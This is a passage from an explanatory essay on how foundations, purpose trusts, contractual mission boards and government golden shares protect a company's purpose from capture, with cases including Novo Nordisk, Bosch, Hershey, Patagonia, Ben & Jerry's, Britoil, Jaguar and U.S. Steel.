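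The Foundation's wealth also helped. BioSpace reported that the value of Novo Holdings' assets fell by 34 per cent in 2025, mainly because of Novo Nordisk's shares, yet the Foundation awarded a record 11.8 billion kroner that year. Apart from its stakes in the two companies, Novo Holdings had 238 billion kroner in other investments, enough to fund awards at that rate for about 20 years. A guardian with such large outside investments can offend its company's investors without putting its short-term funding at risk.

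This is the clearest case so far of a guardian that used its power and kept it. But the Foundation used that power to make the company compete harder, not to refuse a profitable product on charitable grounds, and ordinary investors might well have demanded the same changes if they had held the votes. The change of chief executive in May comes closer to OpenAI's experience, although Novo Nordisk's own board agreed to it. A foundation that forced out a successful and popular chief executive for neglecting patients would face much stronger resistance.

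The foundation's control has not yet brought a recovery. Novo Nordisk forecast that sales and operating profit would each fall by 4 to 12 per cent in 2026. Foundation ownership also did not prevent job cuts, which the company had completed by August 2026. Schmidt and Frovst (2026) found in *Flere end ventet forsvandt i Novo Nordisks store fyringsrunde* that the Danish workforce had shrunk by far more than the 5,000 jobs in the original plan.

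### Bosch's split between votes and capital

Robert Bosch founded the German engineering company that bears his name and died in 1942. His heirs and executors carried out his wishes in the 1960s by separating the shares' economic rights from their votes. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, holds about 94 per cent of the capital and has no votes. A partnership called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand holds about 93 per cent of the votes and practically no capital. The Bosch family owns most of the rest of both. (Patagonia, the American clothing company, adopted a similar split in 2022.)

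If Bosch pays out €100 million in dividends, the charity receives about €94 million and spends it on health, education and international understanding. It can't elect a director, demand a larger dividend or object to a new factory. The partnership can do all of that, but its members gain almost nothing from it. Even if they stopped paying dividends, they couldn't keep the money themselves. They would also gain little from selling the company, because the proceeds would go to the charity and the family. A buyer who wanted both profits and control would need shares from both bodies.

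The arrangement removes an investor's usual reason to capture a company, but it does less to stop executives from doing so. The partnership chooses its own members, and former Bosch managers are prominent among them. Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, previously the company's finance chief, became both the partnership's managing partner and chair of the supervisory board in 2022. People who have spent their careers at Bosch know the business well, but they may be slow to notice when it serves its managers better than anyone else. The charity bears the cost when that happens and has no vote. Employees are the main internal check, because German law lets them elect half of a large company's supervisory board, although the chair can break ties.

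Public supervision is also weaker here than the word *Stiftung*, German for foundation, suggests. The charity is a limited company with charitable status, so the state foundation authority does not supervise it as it would an ordinary foundation. The tax office still checks how the charity uses its money.

### Hershey and the sale that Pennsylvania stopped

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a school for orphaned boys in 1909. They had no children, and in 1918 he gave the school's trust his shares in the Hershey company. The school now educates about 2,000 children from poor families for free. In 2002 the trust held about a third of the company's shares but more than three-quarters of the votes, because it owned a class of shares with ten votes each.

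That July the trustees announced they were looking for a buyer. More than half of the school's wealth was in one company, so the school risked serious losses if the company declined. The trustees said the attorney general's office had encouraged them to diversify. But the town of Hershey depends on the company, and a buyer might have closed the factories. Employees, residents and former pupils protested in the streets.

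Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was the Republican candidate for governor that autumn, asked the county court that oversees charities to halt the sale, arguing that it would harm the community. In early September the judge barred the trustees from agreeing to any sale without the court's approval, and an appeal court upheld the order. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion, but on 17 September the trustees voted ten to seven to reject the offer and keep the company.

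The law professors Klick and Sitkoff estimated the cost in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) by comparing the movement of Hershey's shares with the movement expected from the wider market. The shares gained more than 25 per cent on news of the proposed sale and lost nearly 12 per cent when it collapsed. They estimated that the intervention cost shareholders about $2.7 billion in total, including about $850 million lost by the trust and therefore by the schoolchildren it exists to support. Hershey's shares later rose a great deal, so keeping them was no disaster for the school, but the trustees could have invested the proceeds of a sale in other companies that also grew.

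Fisher probably protected the town more than the trust's purpose. The trust's beneficiaries are poor children, who needed a secure endowment, and diversifying would have provided one. His candidacy also gave him a strong reason to listen to angry voters. His best defense is that Milton Hershey built the town as well as the factory and the school, and meant them to support one another. If the founder's purpose included a thriving community, the attorney general could claim to be defending it, but he still put local workers' interests ahead of those of the children the charity serves.

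The state then changed the trust itself. Within months, most of the trustees who had supported the sale had left. A new Pennsylvania law required trustees who controlled a company in this way to consider the effect on the community and to notify the attorney general before giving up control. Later the trust bought a struggling golf course for about $12 million, well above its appraised value, and the attorney general's office spent years investigating that purchase and the trustees' pay. The office and the trust first agreed on reforms in 2013. In 2016, after a new inquiry, the trust accepted a ten-year limit on service, and several long-serving members agreed to leave. That summer the food company Mondelez offered about $23 billion for Hershey and gave up after the company's board refused.

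These later inquiries are better evidence for public supervision than the blocked sale, which the children might have gained from. Overpaying for a golf course does nothing for the pupils, and no pupil was in a position to sue. The office that blocked the sale was also the only outsider with the power to investigate how the trustees spent the trust's money.

### Research on foundation-owned companies

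Economists would expect companies like these to do badly. The foundation that controls them has no owners, so nobody gets richer by making the managers work harder. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has done much of the research testing this, because Denmark has many such companies and good records of them.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared large companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that foundation-controlled companies did at least as well as the others in accounting profits, market value and risk-adjusted share returns. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) studied a wider set of Danish companies over time and found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite a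 finding from the Danish research that about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10 per cent of others.

Low debt helps explain why foundation-owned companies last so long, since a company that owes little can survive several bad years that would bankrupt a heavily indebted rival. But it may also pass up investments that would have paid off, and a company can last for decades because nobody is able to close it. Survival alone is therefore a poor measure of success, which makes the findings on profitability important.

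*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, a study Hansmann and Thomsen circulated in 2013, examines why some foundations do better than others. They followed 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and scored each one for the distance between the foundation and the company's managers. A foundation whose board consisted of the company's own executives would score low, and one with separate members and a separate organisation would score high. Companies with more distance performed better, probably because a more distant foundation judges the managers by their results, as an owner would, whereas managers who run the foundation have to judge their own work.

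Novo Nordisk's score on this measure fell when Sørensen, its former chief executive, became chair of both boards. OpenAI's two overlapping boards would also score low. But success may partly cause high scores, since a large and successful company can afford a separate holding company and attract distinguished outsiders to its foundation. The study can't rule this out because it shows only a correlation among Danish companies.

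A more serious problem with all of these comparisons is that founders choose which companies to give away, and few would endow a charity with a failing one. Suppose 100 founders each own a company, and half of the companies earn 12 per cent a year while the other half earn 6 per cent. If 20 founders, all from the better half, give their companies to foundations, those 20 companies will earn 12 per cent and the remaining 80 will average 8.25 per cent. The foundations would look like better owners even if they had no effect on returns. Comparing companies of similar size in the same industry reduces the problem, but it doesn't account for what the founders knew about their own firms.

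Researchers could get closer to an answer by following companies before and after the gift, or by studying founders who used a foundation for reasons unrelated to the business, such as having no children. The evidence so far is strong enough to reject the prediction that a company without ordinary owners will fail, but much too weak to show that giving a company to a foundation makes it more profitable. Profit and survival are also poor measures of capture, because a foundation's managers could run a stable, lucrative company for their own benefit for 50 years and it would count as a success in most of these studies.

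### Self-appointing boards and public supervision

Critics of industrial foundations object that a board which chooses its own successors is accountable to nobody. Shareholders can sell their shares or vote against directors, and voters can remove ministers, but no outsider could have voted Sørensen off the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board in 2025. One-year terms might even make the problem worse, because the majority could quickly drop a colleague who asked awkward questions.

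Defenders reply that the state supervises the board. The Danish Business Authority must approve changes to a foundation's statutes and can remove a board member for serious misconduct. An official committee publishes recommendations on good governance, and a foundation that departs from one must explain why in its annual report. The Novo Nordisk Foundation follows all of them except the recommendation that board members serve terms of two to four years. It uses one-year terms, which it argues make it easier to coordinate appointments across its companies. The board's three employee representatives are another check, since the other seven members do not choose them.

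This reply is convincing for theft and clear breaches of the statutes. It is less convincing for poor judgement or slow drift, because this kind of supervisor checks whether a board acted lawfully, and many harmful decisions are lawful. A supervisor with wider powers could correct more mistakes, but Fisher's campaign against the Hershey sale suggests it might also use those powers for its own voters. Under the Danish approach, more bad decisions by foundations go uncorrected, but there is less political interference. In the Novo Nordisk dispute, both sides kept to the law, so the authority had no obvious reason to judge whether Lund or Sørensen had the better plan.

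## Patagonia and Ben & Jerry's: a trust with the votes and a mission board without them

A public authority oversees, however loosely, any Danish or German foundation that owns a company. A purpose trust that is not a charity usually has no such oversight and depends on its enforcer, the person named to sue the trustees. The clothing company Patagonia has had such a trust as its only voting shareholder since 2022. The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's relied on a contract instead. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, they agreed that an independent board would look after its social mission, but Unilever got the shares. Twenty-five years later, members of that board were arguing in court over whether they had any right to sue.

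### Why courts refused trusts without a beneficiary

Under the common law, the judge-made law that American states inherited from England, courts usually refused to enforce a trust with no beneficiary who could sue the trustees. In *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*, Gary (2025) traces how this rule developed and how legislatures loosened it.

Charities were always the main exception, because an attorney general or another official can sue for the public. But a trust to maintain a grave, pay for masses or feed a dog had neither a human beneficiary nor a public benefit. Courts also worried that some purposes were too vague for a judge to tell whether the trustee had followed them. And because a purpose can continue indefinitely, such a trust could tie up property for ever, which the rule against perpetuities exists to prevent. That rule generally limited a private trust to the lifetime of someone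 alive at the start plus 21 years.

Some judges struck these trusts down. Others tolerated them as "honorary" trusts, which a trustee could choose to carry out but nobody could enforce. If the trustee did nothing, the founder's heirs could claim the property. An entrepreneur who left a company on these terms would have depended on the trustee's willingness to carry out her purpose.

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted, solved the main problem by letting the founder name an enforcer and having a court choose one if she doesn't. But its drafters wrote these rules for trusts that maintain graves or care for pets. The code suggests a limit of 21 years, and it lets a judge take away any property that the purpose doesn't need. A court used a similar power to cut the trust that the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left for her dog to $2 million. That power makes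 sense for a pet trust, but a company's founders would not want a judge to decide that their trust's purpose needed only half the shares.

Delaware dropped both restrictions. Its statute allows any purpose "that is not impossible of attainment", sets no time limit and leaves most of the details to the trust agreement. Offshore financial centres such as Jersey and Bermuda also allow purpose trusts. In Jersey, financiers use them to hold the shares of companies that exist only to issue debt, so using a purpose trust is not evidence of good intentions.

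### Who does what in an Oregon stewardship trust

In 2019 Oregon created the stewardship trust, a type of purpose trust designed to own businesses. Gary helped draft the law, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but she explains clearly how its parts work together. The idea came from Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor with about 200 employees. Its founders wanted to retire without selling to a buyer who might drop its environmental mission, and in 2018 they had to use a Delaware trust because Oregon's law was unsuitable.

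The trustee of a stewardship trust holds legal title to the shares. A stewardship committee of at least three people decides how to vote them, and therefore who sits on the company's board. An enforcer watches both. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill 2598* (2019), the enforcer has the rights of a beneficiary, including the rights to get information about the trust and to go to court. OregonLaws' *ORS 130.193* bars anyone from holding two of these roles at once.

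If the committee of an organic produce company elected directors who planned to switch to cheaper conventional vegetables, the trustee and the enforcer could object. The trustee must normally follow the committee's instructions, but can refuse one that plainly contradicts the trust's terms. The enforcer could read the committee's annual report and ask a judge to stop the plan.

The committee can remove the enforcer, and it can replace the trustee by majority vote after giving the enforcer notice. By default, it cannot choose the next enforcer. The founder can write a separate procedure for that into the trust agreement, and a court fills the post if it is empty. A committee that dismisses a troublesome enforcer therefore gains some time but may get another who is just as troublesome. Founders can also let the committee appoint the enforcer, but this would remove most of the protection the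 enforcer provides.

A stewardship trust can last forever if its terms say so. The enforcer and every member of the committee must agree to any amendment. With a committee of three, four people could rewrite the trust's purpose without asking a judge or a public official, but any one of them could block the change. The founder's choice of how to fill those seats therefore matters more than anything in the statute.

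Employees, farmers, customers, investors, and allies such as nonprofits elect Organically Grown's committee. Voters must qualify. An employee, for example, needs three years' service and must pass a written test on the company's purpose and governance. Electing the committee avoids the self-appointing boards that critics of industrial foundations dislike, and it gives the people most likely to notice a change of direction a formal way to oppose it. But it also gives each group a reason to interpret the company's purpose in its own favour.

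### Patagonia's transfer in 2022

Yvon Chouinard founded Patagonia in 1973. By 2022 he was in his eighties, and his family owned the whole company. In *Earth is now our only shareholder*, Chouinard (2022) explained why he neither sold the company nor took it public. A buyer might abandon its environmental values or dismiss its staff, and stock market investors would press for quick profits.

The family gave all of Patagonia's voting shares, about 2 per cent of the stock, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. It gave the other 98 per cent, which has no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that pays for conservation and can also support political candidates. If Patagonia pays a dividend of $100 million, Holdfast gets $98 million and the trust gets $2 million.

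The trust elects Patagonia's board. The company also needs the trust's approval for major transactions and for any change to the corporate charter, including the commitment to give 1 per cent of sales to environmental groups. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Patagonia reinvents itself again*, the trust can also remove the chief executive if the board fails to, and can never sell its shares.

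Most of the people Patagonia names as making these decisions for the trust belong to the Chouinard family. The trustee is a company, Four Seas, LLC, which also acts for Holdfast. According to Patagonia's *Travaux en cours 2025 Rapport d'impact* (2025), the Chouinards sit on the board of Four Seas with one independent member and Greg Curtis, who runs both the trust and Holdfast. Chouinard announced that the family would elect and oversee the trust's leadership. Four Chouinards also sit on Patagonia's nine-member board. The family therefore helps to run the company, leads the shareholder that oversees it and guides the nonprofit that spends its profits.

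Fortune (2022) objected that the Chouinards had given away only the profits and had kept control. That is accurate, but as at Bosch, the people with the votes cannot live on the dividends or profit from a sale, so they have little to gain by acting against the company's purpose. Fast Company Middle East points out that generous executive pay could still pass as reinvestment in the business.

Patagonia's board decides twice a year how much to pay out, after setting aside what the company needs. In 2022 the company expected to pay about $100 million a year, depending on how business went. By the time of the 2025 report, about three years later, Holdfast had received $180 million in total. Tariffs, a weak market or ordinary caution could explain the difference, and there is no sign of abuse. But Holdfast, like Bosch's charity, has no vote it could use to demand more.

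The trust has an outside enforcer, which Patagonia calls the "Protector" and describes as independent. The Protector's power depends partly on who can dismiss him or her and partly on how the trust's purpose is worded. A Protector could easily prove to a judge that Patagonia had stopped giving away 1 per cent of its sales, but would find it much harder to prove that opening 50 new shops was incompatible with saving the planet. The founders tried to make the purpose more specific by adding a written philosophy to the trust's documents. Under it, for example, growth must never outpace the company's ability to make high-quality products or the Earth's ability to recover. These principles would help a Protector argue a case, although the directors could answer most of them with a favourable forecast.

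For now, the family probably protects the purpose better than any of these documents could, because its members set that purpose and know what they meant by it. Protecting it will be harder once Four Seas is run by people who never worked with Yvon Chouinard. They will have inherited complete voting control, and the Protector may be the only outsider who can take them to court.

### A veto over a sale and little else

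Some founders want to give up less power than they would to a trust that elects the whole board. Under the private golden share model, the people who run the company keep nearly all the votes, and an outside foundation holds one special share. The foundation can veto only a sale of the company or a change to its protected purpose. If the managers hold 99 per cent of the votes and all of them want to sell to a private equity fund, the foundation can still stop the sale, but it can't stop them from closing a factory.

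Gary notes that the German company Waschbär uses this model. Its owner's children had chosen other careers, and he wanted to preserve the firm's values and reward the employees who had helped him revive it.

At Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, the veto protects limits on how owners can profit. In 2018 its owners, Christian Kroll and Tim Schumacher, gave up the right to sell the company for a profit or take profits out of it. The Purpose Foundation, which promotes this kind of ownership, took a small stake with a veto so that no later owner could cancel those terms. Kroll and his colleagues kept running the search engine.

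One advantage of this limited role is that the foundation does not need to understand search engines or keep up with the company's strategy. It also has little opportunity to capture the company, because it can refuse things but cannot order them. However, it cannot stop managers who neglect the purpose without formally changing it. The holder of a golden share could have blocked the sale of Ben & Jerry's to Unilever, for instance, but would have had no say in the later arguments about what the company could tell the public.

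### The board that came with the sale of Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started their company in Vermont in 1978 and combined selling ice cream with left-wing campaigning. By 2000 the company had outside shareholders, so the founders could not simply give it to a trust as the Chouinards later did with Patagonia. Unilever bought it for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. The sale required an independent board to provide leadership on the social mission and protect the integrity of the brand.

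Unilever made an unusual concession when it bought the company, agreeing by contract to leave certain questions to directors who might embarrass it. The arrangement lasted about two decades without a serious public break, perhaps because the campaigning helped to sell ice cream and so suited both parties.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling its products in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded the next year by selling the brand's trademark rights in Israel. Ben & Jerry's sued, and the two sides settled. In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of censoring its statements on the war in Gaza and of breaking the settlement by withholding $2.5 million from the company and $2 million from Palestinian almond farmers. It later complained that Unilever had tried to suppress criticism of Donald Trump and had forced out a chief executive who supported its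 activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports.

### How the new parent replaced the directors

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9 per cent stake. That month Anuradha Mittal lost her position as chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board. Magic Baltimore reports that by 1 January 2026 the only directors left were the chief executive and one whom Unilever had appointed.

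Magnum says it did not remove any directors in the sense the contract restricts. It says they had become ineligible, some because they had served too long and others because of alleged misconduct. It calls the changes ordinary corporate governance, consistent with the 2000 agreement. The former directors call them a coordinated attempt to dismantle the board.

The dispute also involved the charitable foundation that Ben & Jerry's funds, which gives grants to groups working on causes such as racial equity and the environment. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the foundation won permission to join the lawsuit in March 2026, after Magnum stopped funding it. The foundation's president, Liz Bankowski, accused Magnum of withholding money because earlier commitments had become inconvenient. Magnum replied that it was fully committed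 to Ben & Jerry's and would continue to fund the foundation.

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who joins or leaves the board. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names. Magnum, which replaced Unilever as the main defendant, welcomed the decision.

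Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and said it intended to replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added the directors improperly and that the dispute was about whether it would still take unpopular positions. A spokeswoman, Alex Gerrity, said the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement required and that it remained committed to its progressive values. Cohen has asked Magnum to sell the brand to investors who share those values and has threatened a boycott of Magnum's other products.

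The personal accusations are also in dispute. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum in San Francisco for defamation, claiming that they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. The companies want the case dismissed. In September Magnum alleged that she had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

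Both sides have an interest in their own version, and no court has decided which is true. If Magnum is right about Mittal, somebody needed the power to remove her, since independence should not protect a chair who mistreats people. Limits on how long directors serve are also common, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation has one. But at Ben & Jerry's, the company that the board was supposed to restrain decided which directors were still eligible. Even if every decision was correct, an owner that can remove directors this way has a great deal of influence over their successors.

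The surviving challenge to the eligibility rules could still change this. If the directors win, the parent might have to reinstate some of them or use a different process. A clear finding that the agreement allowed the rules would make Magnum's account much stronger and suggest that the weakness was in the contract from the start.

### The difference that votes make

If Patagonia's chief executive wanted to silence the company on climate policy, the trust could replace the directors and, if necessary, the chief executive without going to court. The chief executive would need legal grounds to challenge the trust's decision. At Ben & Jerry's, the parent acted first and the independent directors had to sue. The parent kept running the business during the years of litigation that followed.

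Castel's ruling shows a further weakness in relying on a contract. When a parent breaks a promise to its subsidiary, the natural party to sue is the subsidiary, which the parent usually controls. Unless the contract clearly gives the independent directors the right to sue, the parent can decide whether anyone enforces the promise. If Castel's reading stands, the founders of Ben & Jerry's secured independent directors but did not give them the power to sue over most of what they were meant to protect.

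The comparison favors Patagonia partly because nobody has attacked its trust. Ben & Jerry's board had to deal with a large owner that disagreed with it about a war, while Patagonia's trust oversees directors who largely share its views, some of whom are also members of the trust. No outsider can buy the voting shares, so a serious attack would probably have to come through Four Seas. There is no record of the trust refusing the company anything important or of the Protector taking the trustee to court.

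Patagonia also did not need outside capital. It was already profitable, and its sales reached about $1.47 billion in the 2025 financial year. The Chouinards asked for no payment when they gave up their shares. A company that must buy out its founders or pay for rapid growth has to offer investors something in place of votes.

Organically Grown did this on a much smaller scale. It borrowed from RSF Social Finance, which lends to businesses with a social purpose, to buy half of the voting shares at once and give its trust control. It also sold non-voting preferred shares, with a minimum investment of $25,000. These paid a basic dividend of 5 per cent, with more if the company did well, and investors could ask for their money back after five years.

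That right gives them some power even without votes. If many of them asked to leave at once, the company might have to cut spending on its mission or find new investors on worse terms. Organically Grown reduced this risk by choosing investors who cared about organic farming and by spreading repayments over three years. Its investors also help elect the trust's stewardship committee, though the other four groups can outvote them.

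## Government golden shares, from British privatisations to U.S. Steel

Governments were the first to use the kind of veto that protects Ecosia from a sale. A state that holds a golden share usually has no claim on the company's profits and does not run the business, but the company needs the state's consent for certain decisions. British ministers created a dozen of these shares in the 1980s but let the takeover go ahead in two famous contests. In 2025 President Trump obtained a golden share with much broader powers in U.S. Steel, and within months the White House claimed to have used it.

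### What British governments wanted

Margaret Thatcher's governments sold many state-owned companies on the stock market. A company with thousands of new shareholders is easy to take over, because a bidder only has to offer them more than the market price. Ministers wanted private owners for Rolls-Royce's jet engines and Vickers' shipyards, but would not accept just any owner. Keystone Law's *Do golden shares really protect control?* (2026) explains that golden shares preserved some state influence over industries the government considered vital, such as energy and defence. A December 1987 list in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, names 12 companies in which the government held "special shares", its term for golden shares.

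The government also held a golden share in Jaguar, although luxury cars have little to do with national security. According to Hansard (1986), ministers wanted to protect the company from unwelcome bids "in its formative years" outside state ownership.

Jaguar's special share protected a rule in the company's articles of association, its internal rulebook, that barred anyone from holding more than 15 per cent of the shares. Shareholders could normally delete such a rule with a 75 per cent majority, but to let a buyer exceed this limit they also needed the written consent of the trade secretary, who held the special share. The share did not allow the minister to appoint directors or keep a factory open, and it was due to expire on 31 December 1990.

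The share in Britoil, a North Sea oil producer, was stronger. If a bidder offered to buy or gained control of more than half of the company, the government could use a controlling vote to decide who sat on the board. The Britoil share also had no fixed end date. Most special shares lasted until the government asked the company to redeem them, though Jaguar's was one of the exceptions (Hansard, 1988).

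### Britoil: the government bargains its veto away

Nigel Lawson, energy secretary when the government began selling Britoil in 1982, promised MPs that the government's special share would be "the most formidable deterrent" to any buyer it found unacceptable. In December 1987 BP, Britain's largest company, started buying Britoil's shares. On 18 December the Treasury said it intended to use the special share to stop any bidder from controlling the board. Thatcher (1988) repeated this in a letter to the leader of the opposition in January.

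By 1 February the American oil company Arco had agreed to sell BP its 24 per cent stake in Britoil, which gave BP nearly 54 per cent, according to Hansard (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *British Remove Major Obstacle to Britoil Sale* reported that later that month BP held almost 80 per cent, in a bid that valued Britoil at £2.5 billion.

On 23 February Lawson, by now chancellor of the exchequer, told the House of Commons that the government did not intend to use its rights as long as BP kept several promises (Hansard, 1988). BP would spend £300 million to £325 million a year on British North Sea exploration by 1990, compared with about £200 million for the two companies in 1988. It would run its British, Norwegian and Irish oilfields from Glasgow, move at least 50 senior managers and specialists to Scotland, and avoid cutting total staff in Glasgow and Aberdeen because of the takeover. The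 government would also have a say in choosing Britoil's chairman and most of its other non-executive directors.

Opposition MPs called this a surrender. Alex Salmond pointed out that the exploration budget was smaller than what the two companies had spent in 1985. Lawson replied that oil prices had collapsed since then. Tam Dalyell noted that BP said only that it "expects" to increase its support for university research. Lawson said the government could still use the share to dismiss Britoil's entire board if BP broke its word.

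The government did have that power, but a minister would have found it very awkward to use. He would have had to overrule an owner with 80 per cent of the shares and choose the board of a company that the government had sold in order to stop running it. BP seems to have guessed that he would not. Lawson was right that the share had achieved something, since BP would have had little reason to promise jobs in Glasgow without it. By his account, it had also kept Britoil independent for more than five years. But BP still ended the independence that ministers had promised in 1982 to protect.

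### Jaguar: the government waives its veto before anyone bids

By autumn 1989 Ford and General Motors were building stakes in Jaguar, which needed money to develop new models. On 31 October the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told the Commons that he would consent to removing the 15 per cent limit if shareholders voted for it. He had informed Jaguar's managers of the decision but not consulted them, as Hansard (1989) shows. In November Ford announced that it would buy the company for $2.38 billion. General Motors did not bid and publicly called the price unjustified, according to Honest John's *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989).

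Ridley had some good arguments for the waiver. The share had only 14 months left, so a buyer could have waited for it to expire. Jaguar's chairman was already talking to possible partners. Bryan Gould, who attacked the waiver for the Labour Party, had himself written to Ridley in September suggesting that it might be better to settle the company's future quickly than to wait for the share to expire.

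Gould's better objection was that Ridley had given up his consent without asking for anything in return. Lawson had at least obtained promises from BP. Ridley answered that the share was not meant for bargaining over factories and research, and that the board should decide which partner was best.

In both cases, the takeover went ahead because the ministers who held the vetoes preferred it and nobody else could use the vetoes, not because of a mistake in the drafting. Dave Nellist, a Labour MP from Coventry, where Jaguar had its headquarters, asked why Ridley did not give the share to the workforce if he did not want it. Jaguar's workers might also have agreed to Ford's takeover, but probably in exchange for firmer guarantees about jobs.

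### Rolls-Royce: a share still in force

The government still holds its special share in Rolls-Royce, whose engines power military aircraft and whose reactors power Britain's nuclear submarines. The share has no vote at shareholders' meetings and pays no dividend, but shareholders need the government's consent to change certain rules in the company's articles. Those rules cap any single foreign holding at 15 per cent and restrict large disposals and the nationality of the directors.

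Ministers have sometimes chosen to loosen this arrangement. In August 1989 Ridley raised the limits on foreign ownership at Rolls-Royce and the aircraft maker British Aerospace, after an agreement with the European Commission (Hansard, 1989). Rolls-Royce has stayed independent. The share may have deterred foreign bidders, or they may have assumed that no British government would let them buy the company anyway. Since 2022 a separate law has let ministers block takeovers on national security grounds even where they hold no share.

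### The European Court's four conditions

In 1999 The Independent reported that the British Treasury owned 14 golden shares but had trouble recalling the number. The European Commission had become interested in them because European law guarantees the free movement of capital between member states. A French investor has less reason to buy shares in a British company if a minister can forbid the purchase or veto what the company does afterwards.

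The European Court of Justice ruled on arrangements in Portugal, France and Belgium in 2002, and in Spain and Britain in 2003. It did not ban golden shares outright. A state could keep special powers over a private company if they met four conditions:

1. The powers serve a legitimate public interest, such as a secure energy supply in a crisis. An economic preference, for instance for national owners, is not enough.
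2. They are proportionate, so they go no further than that interest requires.
3. The state applies objective criteria that investors can know in advance.
4. Anyone affected can ask a court to review the decision.

France lost the case over its golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Any investor needed the economy minister's approval before passing a tenth, a fifth or a third of the capital or the votes. The minister could also stop Elf from selling its holdings in four subsidiaries. The judges accepted that France had a legitimate interest in its oil supply. But the rules did not specify when the minister would refuse, so investors could not predict the decision and a court would have had little basis for reviewing it.

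Belgium won a similar case about its gas company Distrigaz and a pipeline company, SNTC. The companies had to notify the minister before they sold strategic assets such as pipelines or changed their use. They did not need his prior approval and could go ahead unless he objected within a short, fixed period. He could object only if the transaction threatened the country's energy policy, and he had to give written reasons, which the company could challenge in court.

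The difference matters most when a minister is reluctant to decide. An investor in Elf had to wait for the minister's approval, which gave the minister a chance to ask for favours. In Belgium, a minister's delay helped the company.

The British case concerned the airport operator BAA, whose articles contained a 15 per cent limit like Jaguar's and required consent for the sale of certain airports. Britain argued that these were ordinary company rules that shareholders had accepted. The court disagreed because the state had put the rules there by using its public powers, which investors could not do. (The treaty stopped binding Britain after it left the European Union.)

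In 2007 the court applied the same reasoning to Volkswagen. A special German law capped each shareholder at 20 per cent of the votes, however many shares it held, and required 80 per cent approval for major decisions instead of the usual 75 per cent. It also let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board. Lower Saxony owned about 20 per cent of the company, so it could block major changes and no other shareholder could outvote it. Germany argued that the law protected workers and small shareholders, but it did not persuade the judges that government needed these powers to protect them.

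Germany then repealed the voting cap and the right to appoint board members but kept the 80 per cent rule. In 2013 the court accepted that this complied with its earlier ruling. Lower Saxony can therefore still block major changes, but by voting shares that it paid for.

### What the U.S. Steel share covers

The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase, and Trump opposed it too before changing his mind. He approved it in June 2025 after Nippon Steel accepted a national security agreement with the government and had U.S. Steel issue a single "Class G" share. The share gives the government no financial stake. It does give the holder the right to appoint one director, and Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) lists the main decisions for which the company needs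 consent:

- reducing the investment that Nippon Steel promised to make
- changing U.S. Steel's name or moving its headquarters
- closing or idling its plants
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
- buying competing American businesses
- certain decisions about trade, labour and foreign suppliers

The promised investment is nearly $11 billion by 2028. According to S&P Global (2025), the restriction on closing or selling plants lasts until June 2027 for the Granite City works in Illinois and until June 2035 for the others, with exceptions for temporary shutdowns. Another term bars the company from selling steel on the spot market at an average price far below the market price.

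The charter names Trump personally. While he is president, the company needs the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold the consent right. The White House insisted that the share belonged to whoever was president, but Trump (2025) wrote in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock". In the letter, he delegated his consent rights to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. Each man keeps his role until he leaves the government or Trump decides otherwise.

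The charter also bars some people from becoming Trump's designee, including anyone who acts for Ancora, an investment firm that tried to replace U.S. Steel's chief executive in early 2025. Someone in the negotiations evidently saw that the president could give the veto to the company's opponents.

Some lawyers think the share is less novel than it looks. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that the government often imposes similar terms when it reviews foreign takeovers, such as requiring American production and a government-approved director. Stephen Heifetz, another former official, added that the agencies that enforce such terms report to the president anyway. However, the president's direct involvement had no real precedent.

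### Granite City: a veto or a threat

In September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City. It reversed the decision later that month. The White House then said it had intervened and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the company Trump would use the golden share, according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025). This is the first known use of the share.

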